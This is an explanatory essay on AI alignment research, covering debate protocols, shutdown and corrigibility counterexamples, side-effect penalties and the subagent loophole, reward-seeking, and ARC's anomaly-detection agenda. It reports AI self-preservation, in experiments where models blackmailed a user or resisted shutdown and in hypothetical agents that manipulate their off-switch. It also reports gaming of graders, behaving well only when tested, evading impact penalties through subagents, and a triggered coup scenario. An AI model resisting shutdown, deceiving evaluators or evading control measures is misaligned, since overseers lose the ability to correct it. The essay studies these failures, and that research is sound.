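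To choose the odds, Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more. Every set of mistakes that would overturn Alice's conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. Subject to that rule, he makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible:

ρ = minimum of t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q

This is the same ρ that measures stability in the 2025 protocol, and mathematicians call it fractional block sensitivity. Bob picks each subclaim with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her mistakes form a set that overturns it, so their weights tᵢ add up to at least 1. Bob therefore picks one of her mistakes with probability at least 1/ρ, even if he doesn't know which subclaims are false. Over d levels, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

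Li and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that is true if a majority of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that 66 do, at least 17 of those must be wrong for the claim to fail, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4, and a random check catches a lie about a quarter of the time. If she says that only 50 do, a single error would overturn the claim, so ρ is 50 and Bob can object that the argument is too fragile to trust. With ρ = 4 and three levels, one debate catches a liar with probability at least 1/64, and 300 debates do so with about 99% probability. The full argument would have 99³ branches, nearly a million.

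This protocol covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate but gives stronger guarantees, which hold for every question instead of on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so Bob doesn't need a strategy tailored to a particular Alice. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

They also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can query but not inspect. A checker that is right with probability 1 − δ needs at least (1 − 2δ)ρ^d human judgements. For the argument with 1,000 subclaims that must all be true, ρ^d is 10³, so a checker that is right 90% of the time needs at least 800. This proves Barnes's objection for arguments of this kind. Cryptographers have avoided similar limits by using the internal structure of a computation, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that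 anyone could use the internal structure of human judgement in the same way. They leave open whether some other relaxation would work.

### Training real debaters

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on questions about long reading passages. They began with a one-billion-parameter model and also tried models with three and eight billion parameters, all tiny by current standards. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge. They trained the estimator after every batch of debates to make its probabilities more accurate, and the prover after every fifth batch.

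The paper's abstract reports that the agents settled into degenerate strategies, exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or no longer conveying useful information. The detailed results show less change than this suggests. The small estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly differed from the original model's, so Guan and Hou remark that an untrained prover would probably have done about as well. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted from the question and the estimator gave probabilities near 50%.

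Guan and Hou argue that the theory's incentives don't automatically produce a learnable strategy, and that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. The first point is fair, given how Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob exists. The second is hard to support with models this small, one of which took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. The debates were also too shallow for serious obfuscation, which the experiment never measured. Guan and Hou acknowledge that the results don't refute the protocol.

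Other debate experiments have gone better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers trained models on mathematics problems with another model as the judge. When they trained a single model to score well with the judge, its scores kept rising while its accuracy peaked early and then fell. Training two models to argue against each other reduced this problem. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), found that debate beat advice from a single AI only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. These results suggest that debate can help in practice, though mathematics problems with known answers are very different from questions that nobody can check.

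### The assumption that remains

| Protocol | What it gained | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | The judge follows one path through a huge argument | Debaters with unlimited computing power |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | An honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself | An argument short enough to write out in steps people can judge |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | A liar can't profit from a flaw that neither side can find | Stable arguments whose subclaims the prover can answer, and training that finds a good estimator |
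| Sensitivity-based debate (2026) | Honesty is the best strategy on every question, at close to the lowest possible cost | Stable arguments whose subclaims the prover can answer |

Debate protocols now depend mostly on the assumption that important questions have stable arguments and that AI systems can find them. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions had no such arguments. Nobody has measured how often important questions do have them. Pfau has proposed one way to start, using questions such as whether a textbook proves theorem X with theorem Y, where only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use. Pfau chose the task because it resembles giving research advice, and said it was unclear what independent evidence would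 look like there.

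## Which alignment problems were first found by looking for counterexamples?

Researchers discovered several alignment problems, including obfuscated arguments, while trying to break proposals. Some of these problems are older than the builder-breaker game, and the earliest concern the simplest safety measure, switching the system off.

### Making an AI indifferent to shutdown

In *Utility indifference* (2010), Armstrong imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. The guard offers little protection, because a very intelligent AI could take control of the detonator or the guard. Armstrong proposed changing the AI's utility function, the formula that scores how good each possible outcome is. If the AI scored an explosion and no explosion equally, it would have no reason to prevent one. Nobody would need to understand the rest of the AI's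 goals to make this change.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examined a version of this idea called the shutdown problem. An agent pursues an ordinary goal until its programmers press a button, then should shut down. It shouldn't try to prevent or cause the press, and any machine it builds should obey the button too.

A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't achieve this. Suppose the agent expects to earn 100 points by carrying on. If shutdown earns 10 points, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutdown earns 1,000, the agent gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Even a reward of exactly 100 stops working once the agent expects a different score from carrying on, for instance if it wins a lottery.

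Utility indifference recalculates the reward for each action the agent considers. If someone presses the button, the agent receives its shutdown score plus a correction:

correction = E[ordinary score | no press] − E[shutdown score | press]

Here E means the expected value. The agent now expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent wouldn't give up any of its ordinary score just to change the chance of a press. They then found two counterexamples.

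In the first, the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machinery stop when someone presses the button would take a little extra work. If the agent skips that work, its shutdown score falls, but the correction rises by the same amount. The agent therefore won't do any extra work to keep the machinery under control, however much damage it might do.

In the second counterexample, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that only watches expects 5 points. But suppose it can build a tiny arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score given no press is 10. The correction makes a press worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. It behaves as if committing to press the button after bad news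 could prevent the bad news. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people would press the button for it.

The paper introduced the concept of corrigibility, the property of tolerating or assisting correction, but did not find a way to achieve it. Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about counterfactuals might fix the coin problem, but that the machinery problem was nearly inherent in the balancing method. Armstrong had already warned in 2010 that a self-improving AI might find ways to undermine its indifference. Soares and colleagues also disliked the obvious alternative of adding a penalty for each kind of manipulation, which they compared to discovering that a toaster burns bread and adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

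### Why an uncertain robot waits

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues tried to give the agent a positive reason to accept shutdown. In their game, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but isn't sure whether the human would like its plan. It can act at once and bypass its off switch, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait, leaving the human free to press the switch.

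The table uses invented figures. A good plan is worth 10 to the human, a bad plan is worth −10, and the human makes the wrong choice 1% of the time.

| Robot's choice | Plan is good | Plan is bad | Expected value if the robot is 60% sure the plan is good | Expected value if it is 99.9% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 | 9.98 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 9.9 | −0.1 | 5.9 | 9.89 |

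The robot that is 60% sure its plan is good does best by waiting, because the human will almost always stop a bad plan and allow a good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human never makes mistakes, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the robot believes. Waiting beats the next best choice by either the robot's expected gain from good plans or its expected loss from bad ones, whichever is smaller. Here the gain is 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the loss is 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the advantage is 4. The advantage disappears only if the robot is certain whether the plan is good or bad.

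If the human chooses correctly 99% of the time, a robot that is 99.9% sure its action is right does better by bypassing the off switch. The same holds at any confidence above 99%, because the robot then trusts its own judgement more than the human's and has no reason to wait. Bypassing the human can be sensible, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler alone to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

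The robot can cause harm when its confidence is mistaken. Suppose its designers gave it a prior, or starting belief, of 99.9% that a plan is good, when only 60% of such plans are. It then carries out a bad plan 40% of the time. Making it wait for the human's decision wouldn't correct its belief. If the human presses the switch, a robot that started at 60% lowers its estimate to about 1.5% and accepts shutdown, but the robot that started at 99.9% lowers its estimate only to about 91%. It concludes that the human probably made a mistake, and still expects to do more good by carrying on.

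### Carey's sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a related counterexample in which the robot's reward function contains an error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader theory behind the off-switch game. In CIRL, a machine learns what a person values by watching what they do.) The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, the programmers have typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty reward function values the risky action at either 2 or 54, so the robot prefers that action whatever the human tells it about θ. When θ is 1, the human loses 50. This happens in 5% of games, so these losses average 2.5 per game, while the best possible result of any game is 2. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because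 the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. Carey notes that, with a trivial change to the example, a wrong prior produces the same failure.

Carey then tried several repairs. If programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the human can earn 0.9 per game, but only if the robot has no route that avoids the point where the order can arrive. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correctly programmed robot shut down. A simple form of utility indifference works if avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings a small benefit, such as spare parts from the button. Carey wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that would work even if programmers had made large errors elsewhere.

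Carey's example violates the 2016 theorem's assumption that the robot's beliefs are right, so it doesn't refute the theorem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left such errors for future work. They had also pointed out that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needed, and then decide. But a shutdown button exists for cases in which the designers made a mistake, so a guarantee that holds only if they made none is not much use as a last resort.

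According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), researchers disagreed about whether the robot's selective obedience was desirable or a flaw. A result from Milli and colleagues supports the view that it is desirable. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises it, an agent that acts on a fallible person's underlying preferences can serve that person better than one that follows literal orders. This is true when the agent has a good model of those preferences, and Carey's objection is about agents that don't. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proved that if the human's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. The last column of the table shows that a little uncertainty may not be enough.

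### Penalties for side effects

Another family of proposals would let an agent have the wrong goal but penalise it for changing the world too much. The agent receives

task reward − β × deviation from a baseline

where β sets the size of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, described three ways in which natural choices of baseline and deviation go wrong.

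If the baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, the agent has a reason to stop anyone from making irreversible changes. In a sushi restaurant, it takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a hungry customer can't eat it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. If the baseline is instead the world as it would have been had the agent done nothing, the agent no longer has a reason to interfere, but it has a reason to undo its own work, which is called offsetting. For example, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back so that it breaks, because it would have broken without the agent. A third problem arises when the penalty depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline. Breaking one vase makes that impossible, so the agent receives no extra penalty for breaking a hundred.

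The repaired penalty compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. It also averages the loss of access over all possible states, so breaking a hundred vases counts for more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues ran simple learning agents in small grid worlds designed to provoke each failure. The agents behaved badly under the flawed penalties but not under the repaired one. The researchers called avoiding these failures a bare minimum, since there might be bad incentives they hadn't thought of.

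*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) proposed a related penalty on changes in an agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. The penalty applied to gains as well as losses, partly because an agent that expected to be shut down could gain ability by avoiding shutdown.

### The subagent loophole

In February 2020, Armstrong published a counterexample to penalties of this kind. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* works through it on a grid. A robot's goal is to press a blue button, and its penalty depends on how quickly it could reach a red one, which starts eight steps away. The direct route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so to avoid the penalty the robot has to take a winding 28-turn corridor. But it could also build a second robot, a subagent, and send it along the direct route in nine turns. The first robot stays eight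 steps from the red button and incurs no penalty. This is faster than taking the corridor as long as building the subagent takes fewer than 19 turns.

If the penalty depends only on the latest action, the subagent can be instructed to do nothing for two turns and then do anything. Switching it on doesn't change the robot's abilities, because the robot could still walk to the red button unhindered. After that, the robot does nothing forever, which never incurs a penalty under this rule, and the subagent can act without restriction.

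Armstrong found limits to the loophole. When the baseline is a world in which the robot never acted, the subagent can go past the red button but can't press it without triggering the penalty. The penalty was meant to stop the robot from gaining the ability to press the button, but now it only discourages pressing it. A penalty for losing abilities is harder to escape, because a robot that gives its only pair of legs to an independent subagent can no longer reach the red button itself. Alex Turner, who had worked on the 2019 proposal, argued that penalising gains in the agent's ability to pursue its own main goal should rule out such tricks.

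An agent can evade the penalty without a subagent. A robot that could stop itself from turning corners could walk straight past the red button without penalty, because it would no longer be able to reach the button. The general flaw is that an agent can evade a penalty on its future options by restricting those options. *Low impact agency* (2023) calls such measures indexical because they depend on what this particular agent can do. A measure based only on the state of the world doesn't have this loophole, since it doesn't matter which machine caused a change. The 2015 heavy machinery counterexample to utility indifference exploited a similar gap between what happens to the original agent and what happens to the machines it builds.

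### Questions with no checkable answer

In 2020, Christiano introduced the term "inaccessible information" while looking for a way to break iterated amplification, the approach in which AI assistants help people judge other AI systems. One of his examples is a model that predicts what Alice will say next. Developers can train and check it against what she says. To predict well, the model may build up a detailed picture of what she is thinking, but nobody can check answers to "What is Alice thinking?" in the same way, so training gives developers no direct way to extract that information.

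In *My research methodology*, Christiano bases his failure story about off-camera events on this objection, and applies it to every method that divides a hard judgement into pieces, including debate and recursive reward modelling. He also noticed that people need to know one particular fact to get a good outcome, namely whether a plan leaves them better off, whereas a power-seeking system can do harm using whatever measurable goal is available.

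The Alignment Research Center turned this counterexample into the ELK problem the following year, and attempts to solve that problem revealed the human simulator and ontology mismatch problems.

### Feedback that fits two systems

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* treats the human simulator as one example of a much larger class. Feedback that fits the behaviour developers want will also fit a system that models the feedback process in detail and pursues good feedback, so more feedback from the same process can't distinguish the two.

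Demski discusses an attempted repair by Tom Everitt and colleagues. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system gets feedback only on the situation it is in, so it can never find evidence against the theory that what matters is the number its reward circuit outputs. If people could also give feedback on hypothetical situations, they could describe one in which the system tampers with that circuit and mark it as bad. This helps, but a breaker can reply that the system might manipulate the people giving this feedback.

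Demski's breaker asks what would happen if a system pursued its feedback, without predicting that it will. A plan that relied on the system seizing its own reward signal would be just as vulnerable, because the breaker would ask what happens if it doesn't.

Turner wanted to know which outcome to expect, and conjectured in a comment on the essay that a model that had just been trained to imitate human data wouldn't represent its own training process in detail. If developers then rewarded it for approaching a diamond, the first updates might attach to its concept of a diamond. That concept would then explain the rewards so well that a concept of the training process would add nothing, so the model might never develop one. Turner thought researchers could test this on existing models. Demski replied that a builder could make this same argument within the game.

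### What experiments found first

Specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of its objective but not the intention, appeared in experiments without anyone having to imagine a counterexample. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. As Soares and colleagues recount, one solution used the tracks on a circuit board as a radio to pick up oscillations from nearby computers. In a breaker's story about hacked cameras, the same failure occurs in a system that understands its judges.

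Resistance to shutdown also did not begin as a counterexample to a proposal. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep itself running, since it can't achieve the goal if it is shut down. The counterexamples found from 2015 to 2017 came from attempts to remove that reason.

### Which of them have appeared in trained systems?

| Concept | Date | Evidence from trained systems |
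|---|---|---|
| Indifferent agents that neglect or misuse the button | 2015 | Still hypothetical |
| Ignoring shutdown because of a wrong prior or reward function | 2017 | Still hypothetical in this form |
| Interference and offsetting | 2018 | Seen in grid worlds built to provoke them |
| Evading an impact penalty through a subagent | 2020 | Still hypothetical |
| Inaccessible information | 2020 | Models know things that people can't extract, but nobody has shown the full failure story |
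| Modelling and pursuing the feedback | Named as a class in 2022 | Partly seen in frontier models |

The last one, which researchers now call reward-seeking, is the best match. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that several frontier models, at intermediate stages of training, reasoned explicitly about what their grader would reward, without special prompting. OpenAI treated this reasoning as evidence of reward-seeking but a poor measure of it, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. The finding shows that a concept of the grader can be present during training, but it doesn't settle Turner's conjecture, which was about models before reward training starts.

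Reward-seeking is hard to measure for the reason Demski gave. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that a model pursuing the grader's approval and one pursuing the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Apollo's test trains models on invented documents that change their beliefs about what the grader rewards, so that the two kinds of model should behave differently. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that evidence from the last few years has made reward-seeking look more likely, but that it still isn't clear whether scaling up current training would make models seek reward robustly.

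In another 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that models' awareness of being evaluated had already influenced the results of alignment tests. In 2015, Soares and colleagues had described a more extreme possibility, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an agent behaves as its programmers wish only until it is too powerful for them to correct. The altered test results make that possibility easier to believe, but they don't show that any model is waiting for power. Christiano adds that an AI that simply wanted to be widely deployed would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation.

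The evidence on shutdown is mixed. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall their earlier experiments, in which models from across the industry blackmailed a user to avoid shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A stronger instruction, which gave shutdown priority over everything else, cut Grok 4's rate to 2%. When a Google DeepMind team told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared.

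Thorstad finds the initial resistance unsurprising, because the models had orders to finish a task and shutdown would interrupt it. That is close to Omohundro's argument, which doesn't assume a survival instinct. But an agent with a fixed goal of its own should keep resisting after someone explains the instruction more clearly, and most of these models didn't. Thorstad also notes that nothing harmful was at stake in the mathematics test, so it provides little evidence about whether people could stop a system about to cause a catastrophe.

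The counterexamples to utility indifference and impact penalties may stay hypothetical because they describe agents with explicit utility functions or penalty terms, while developers build frontier models by training neural networks on examples and feedback. A language model could exploit the correction term in an indifference formula only if someone trained it with such a term.

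## Does the method favour clean but impractical schemes?

In the comments on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Alex Turner argued that researchers who keep designing around imagined failures may end up with schemes that nobody can build. In Turner's account, a breaker names a speculative danger and the players treat it as certain. They design around it, the breaker names another, and after enough rounds they are exploring a tiny, contorted part of the possible solutions. Turner thought that hopes for worst-case robustness belonged to that part, and that people working there could lose touch with the real problem.

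Turner's example was the plan of rewarding an imitation-trained model for approaching a diamond. Turner agreed that the model might come to pursue good feedback instead of diamonds, but complained that players tend to conclude that basic reinforcement learning (training by reward) obviously won't work. They then look for an extremely complicated scheme in which the model gains nothing by modelling the feedback. Turner would rather ask which training settings lead to such modelling and which don't. Researchers could find the internal concepts that drive the imitation-trained model's decisions and watch which ones the rewards strengthen.

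Turner also distinguished choosing a scheme to use from choosing what to study. Someone who had to pick a scheme tomorrow would have to rely on today's probability estimates, but a researcher with time for experiments can improve them. If there were a 50% chance that the diamond-trained model would pursue its feedback, the risk would be far too high to use the scheme tomorrow. But an experiment would have an even chance of showing that the simplest method avoids the problem, at least in the models tested.

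### Demski's reply

Demski thought the game already allowed for this, since a builder can answer a counterexample with evidence or run a test. Demski compared the game to a search through branching options, in which researchers look more closely at whichever branch seems most promising. A counterexample makes a branch look less promising but doesn't rule it out, so a team that gets stuck elsewhere should return to it. Perhaps Turner had noticed that people forget to return and treat every counterexample as decisive. If so, Demski suggested, the problem might be how people play the game.

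Turner largely accepted this, and explained that the criticism had been aimed at the game as Turner remembered people playing it. Turner then wrote out an imaginary round in which the breaker says that the model might seize control of its reward, and the builder gives reasons for thinking the risk is low. The breaker asks which training algorithm those reasons assume, and then what would happen if some part of the network were already maximising reward. Turner agreed that a discussion like this would be productive.

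They still disagreed about what large networks are like. Demski suspected that a big enough network contains, by chance, small parts that already model the training process, so training has to push against them. Turner expected early training to build simple features, like the edge detectors in an image-recognition network, which would then shape what the model learned later. He also objected that Demski's argument would rule out every possible training objective, even a perfect one. Demski said that a measure of simplicity that reliably filtered out models of the training process would basically solve the problem of systems that hide their aims. But nobody had found one, and the simplest program that fits a lot of data from our universe might well be a model of the universe, including the training process.

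Demski's defence works for the game as written. But Demski also admitted to a bias against experiments, because tests on current systems don't show how future ones will behave. The builder's right to run a test is of little use if the breaker has already decided that such tests don't count.

### What a strict breaker throws away

An example with invented numbers shows how the bias could work. A practical scheme has five independent weaknesses, each with a 10% chance of causing failure. A clean scheme is 90% likely to be sound, but there is only a 10% chance that anyone will finish building it in time.

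| Scheme | Chance that it works if used | Chance that it is ready in time | Chance that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | 0.9⁵ = 59% | 100% | 59% |
| Clean | 90% | 10% | 9% |

Under the worst-case standard, the breaker rejects the practical scheme at the first objection. The clean scheme survives because nobody can describe how it fails, although it is less than a sixth as likely to help as the practical one. Christiano's rule that a scheme must be competitive doesn't correct this, because it covers the cost of running a finished scheme but not the chance that researchers never finish it.

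The comparison assumes that the risk from each weakness stays at 10%. If each risk grew to 30% as AI systems became more capable, the practical scheme would work 17% of the time, and at about 38% it would be no better than the clean one. Turner could reply that researchers should measure how fast the risks grow. Demski's doubt about experiments applies most strongly here, because a trend in weak systems may not continue in strong ones.

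Correlation between failures can also raise or lower the chance of success. If the five weaknesses had a single cause and always occurred together, the practical scheme would work 90% of the time. But suppose developers have three practical schemes that each work 59% of the time. The chance that at least one works is 93% if they fail independently, but only 59% if they all fail in the same situations. Adding a clean scheme that fails independently of the others would raise that chance by about 0.6 percentage points if the practical schemes fail independently and 3.7 if they fail together, assuming that developers could tell which scheme was working.

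In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano argues that existing methods tend to fail together. Many researchers try to improve behaviour by adjusting the details of training, but very capable models might learn to pursue whatever earns reward in training, regardless of those details. Turner asks which settings avoid the problem. In that case none would, and every method of this kind would fail at once. Christiano also expects monitoring methods to fail together, once people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even after an AI they don't trust points it out.

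Even so, he puts the chance that existing methods break down at only 20–30%, so practical schemes still deserve most of the effort. He also says that one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC's is that existing methods may well be good enough in principle, and developers may still lose control because they implement them badly.

A practical scheme can also remain useful after a worst-case rejection. Christiano and colleagues expected a best-guess approach to ELK to use many of the ideas their breaker had defeated. They saw the rejected strategies as options for developers to try if experiments showed that current methods were failing. The bias does harm when people stop developing those strategies.

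### ARC after the ELK report

ARC is the natural place to look for this bias because it has used the method more than anyone else. Christiano and colleagues had presented the narrowness that worried Turner as an advantage, arguing that if the game could be won at all, aiming for a worst-case solution would greatly reduce the number of ideas worth considering. They hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, which was ambitious given that ARC told job applicants around that time that it had two research staff.

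At the end of the year ELK was still unsolved, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was calling a different open problem central to its approach. The problem was how to formalise the "presumption of independence", which mathematicians use in heuristic arguments to give a reasoned estimate without a proof. Near one million, for example, about one number in 14 is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime about once in 190 tries. That estimate isn't quite right, partly because n and n + 2 are always both odd or both even, but a better argument can allow for this. ARC hoped to explain neural networks in the same way, starting with a rough estimate and adding whatever structure the estimate had missed.

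ARC planned to use such explanations in two ways. One was mechanistic anomaly detection. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, illustrates it with the vault. In this scenario, an AI has guarded the diamond through a large set of training examples in which nobody could tamper with the camera. ARC would build an explanation of why the camera kept showing a diamond, which would depend on the diamond being there. If the camera later showed a diamond for some other reason, the AI's internal activity would no longer match the explanation and an alarm would go off.

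The other was estimating the probability of failures too rare to appear in tests. If a model causes a catastrophe once in 100,000 runs, there is about a 90% chance that none will occur in 10,000 tests, yet a billion uses would produce around 10,000 catastrophes. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. In October 2024, ARC published its first empirical paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025), which it announced in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. The task was to estimate how often models with one to four layers would produce one chosen piece of text in response to random inputs. ARC's method did worse than importance sampling, a standard technique that tries the most likely triggers more often and then corrects for this.

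More recent work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) centres on the matching sampling principle. It holds that for any type of network, someone can estimate average behaviour from the network's internal settings at least as well as by running it on random inputs. The estimate has to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it obeys ARC's rule about unseen behaviour. ARC's Michael Winer illustrates this by asking what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. If someone checks 1,000 of them and finds that 520 do, ordinary sampling puts the share for the whole billion at about 52%. A mechanistic estimate starts from a reason to expect half and doesn't count the 1,000 results as evidence about the other numbers, so it barely moves from 50%. ARC wants mechanistic estimates because sampling would give a misleading estimate for a model that behaves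 well only during tests.

### A critic from inside

Matolcsi, who worked on ARC's theory for just over a year, lost confidence in the plan and explained why in a 2025 series of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. Several of the obstacles look like the pattern Turner described.

Anomaly detection may raise too many false alarms. If a robber attacked the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, an AI might honestly defend the diamond with a swarm of its own. Nothing like this had happened in training, so the alarm might go off although the diamond was safe. Others at ARC agreed that sufficiently strange events would cause false alarms, but Matolcsi expected them whenever a robber brought even a slightly different drill.

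ARC wanted a worst-case solution, so it needed a way to distinguish tampering from harmless surprises. Its proposal relied on half-finished tampering producing inconsistent evidence. If an AI plans to fool two cameras and someone deletes half its actions, one camera may show a diamond while the other shows an empty pedestal. Deleting half of an honest defence may lose the diamond, but the cameras should still agree. ARC had no answer to a counterexample in which the robber also attacks the cameras. An honest AI defends both cameras, and deleting half of its actions leaves one exposed, so the cameras can disagree and the honest AI is wrongly classed as tampering.

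Matolcsi thought the basic idea was clever and that simple experiments in the same spirit were very promising. Researchers could delete parts of a model's input, or add noise to its internal activity, and look for signs of deception. These experiments don't need ARC's explanations. Matolcsi never understood how the proposal fitted with the rest of the plan.

*Low Probability Estimation*, another post in the series, contains a similar case. Matolcsi expected that much simpler tools than ARC's could help developers train models against rare misbehaviour, even if their probability estimates were inaccurate. But Christiano had long ago described an AI that behaves well until someone shows it the prime factors of RSA-2048, then stages a coup. Those factors are astronomically unlikely to appear in any set of test inputs, so training against the estimated risk would not change the AI's plan. ARC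 concluded that it would need a more sophisticated version of the method, but Matolcsi knew of no proposal for one.

Accurate estimates are also difficult for a more ordinary reason. Suppose a model becomes dangerous only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of every 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together about eight times in a trillion. If they always occur together, the figure is one in 5,000, which is 25 million times higher. The correct figure depends on the people writing the prompts, so studying the model may not reveal it. ARC replied that its estimates only have to be as good as the knowledge in the model, but after a year of trying, Matolcsi couldn't explain what that meant.

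These cases support Turner. In two of them, the proposal was close to a simple tool that people could already try, but ARC moved towards something harder because of a far-fetched counterexample. The cases don't show that the simple tools would have been enough. Matolcsi's larger worry was also that nobody at ARC knew what the algorithms would look like, which is a more basic problem than any counterexample.

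### What works in 2026

Winer's account, published the following year, is almost as frank.

| Part of ARC's plan | State according to Winer |
|---|---|
| Estimating a network's average behaviour without sampling | Beats sampling for a basic type of network with random settings |
| Finding the structure that training adds, and using it to improve the estimate | Half-baked, with no non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
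| Handling real-world inputs | Now a series of bounded technical questions, mostly untouched |
| Specifying what behaviour to reward | The most neglected part |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | No precise mathematical statement, and mostly on hold |

The success in the top row holds on average across networks with random settings. The estimate could still be badly wrong for a particular network, and trained networks are far from random. ARC made its clearest progress on a problem where it had relaxed the worst-case standard. According to a post on its blog, ARC's conceptual and theoretical work advanced faster in 2025 than at any time since 2022, when the post's author first interned there.

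ARC still wants the final method to withstand an adversary, which makes the remaining work harder. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that someone reading its code could learn only which outputs follow from which inputs. If someone could scramble a neural network like this, studying the finished network would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch all of training and record new structure as it forms. Developers would presumably have to run ARC's method from the start of training, and couldn't apply it to a model they already had.

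Christiano describes ARC's plan as two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks on its list of test problems. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for instance from 20% to 19.6%. This estimate combines a roughly 10% chance of full success with some smaller ways the work could be useful.

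That is close to the long shot in the invented example, but Christiano has added a way to find out early if it is failing. He says ARC will give up on a method that doesn't scale as well as training. If the whole bet is wrong, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

### Or is the problem simply hard?

ARC's schemes may look impractical because any solution to the problem would look impractical. Outsiders had good reason to look for an easier answer to ELK, but none of the nearly 200 contest entries provided one. Christiano also doubts that any other approach to understanding neural networks can explain ARC's small test networks. If he is right, the worst-case standard isn't what makes those networks hard to explain.

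ARC chose to aim for complete explanations of neural networks partly because its breakers had found counterexamples to weaker methods. The difficulty of explaining a network completely is not evidence that developers need to do so. To find out whether the builder-breaker method discards good schemes, researchers would have to try the rejected schemes on capable systems and count how many worked.

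Developers have in effect tried one of these proposals by continuing to train models with human feedback. The resulting systems are useful to many people, and Turner could fairly cite that. Christiano says these systems are not aligned with human intent and take unintended actions to succeed at their tasks, but he doesn't think existing systems will take over. The breaker's objection concerned much more capable systems, and nobody can safely settle it by experiment.

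So the evidence from ARC fits both explanations. Its counterexamples did add demanding requirements to its plans, as Turner predicted, and the problem was probably already hard without them. We can't tell how much each contributed from a single organisation with an unusually ambitious goal.

### Too vague to break

The game may also have the opposite bias, favouring vague proposals. A breaker needs something definite to attack, and Turner's diamond plan is an easy target because it is clear what the training would involve. A proposal that leaves its central step undefined gives the breaker much less to attack, so it may survive longer than a better one.

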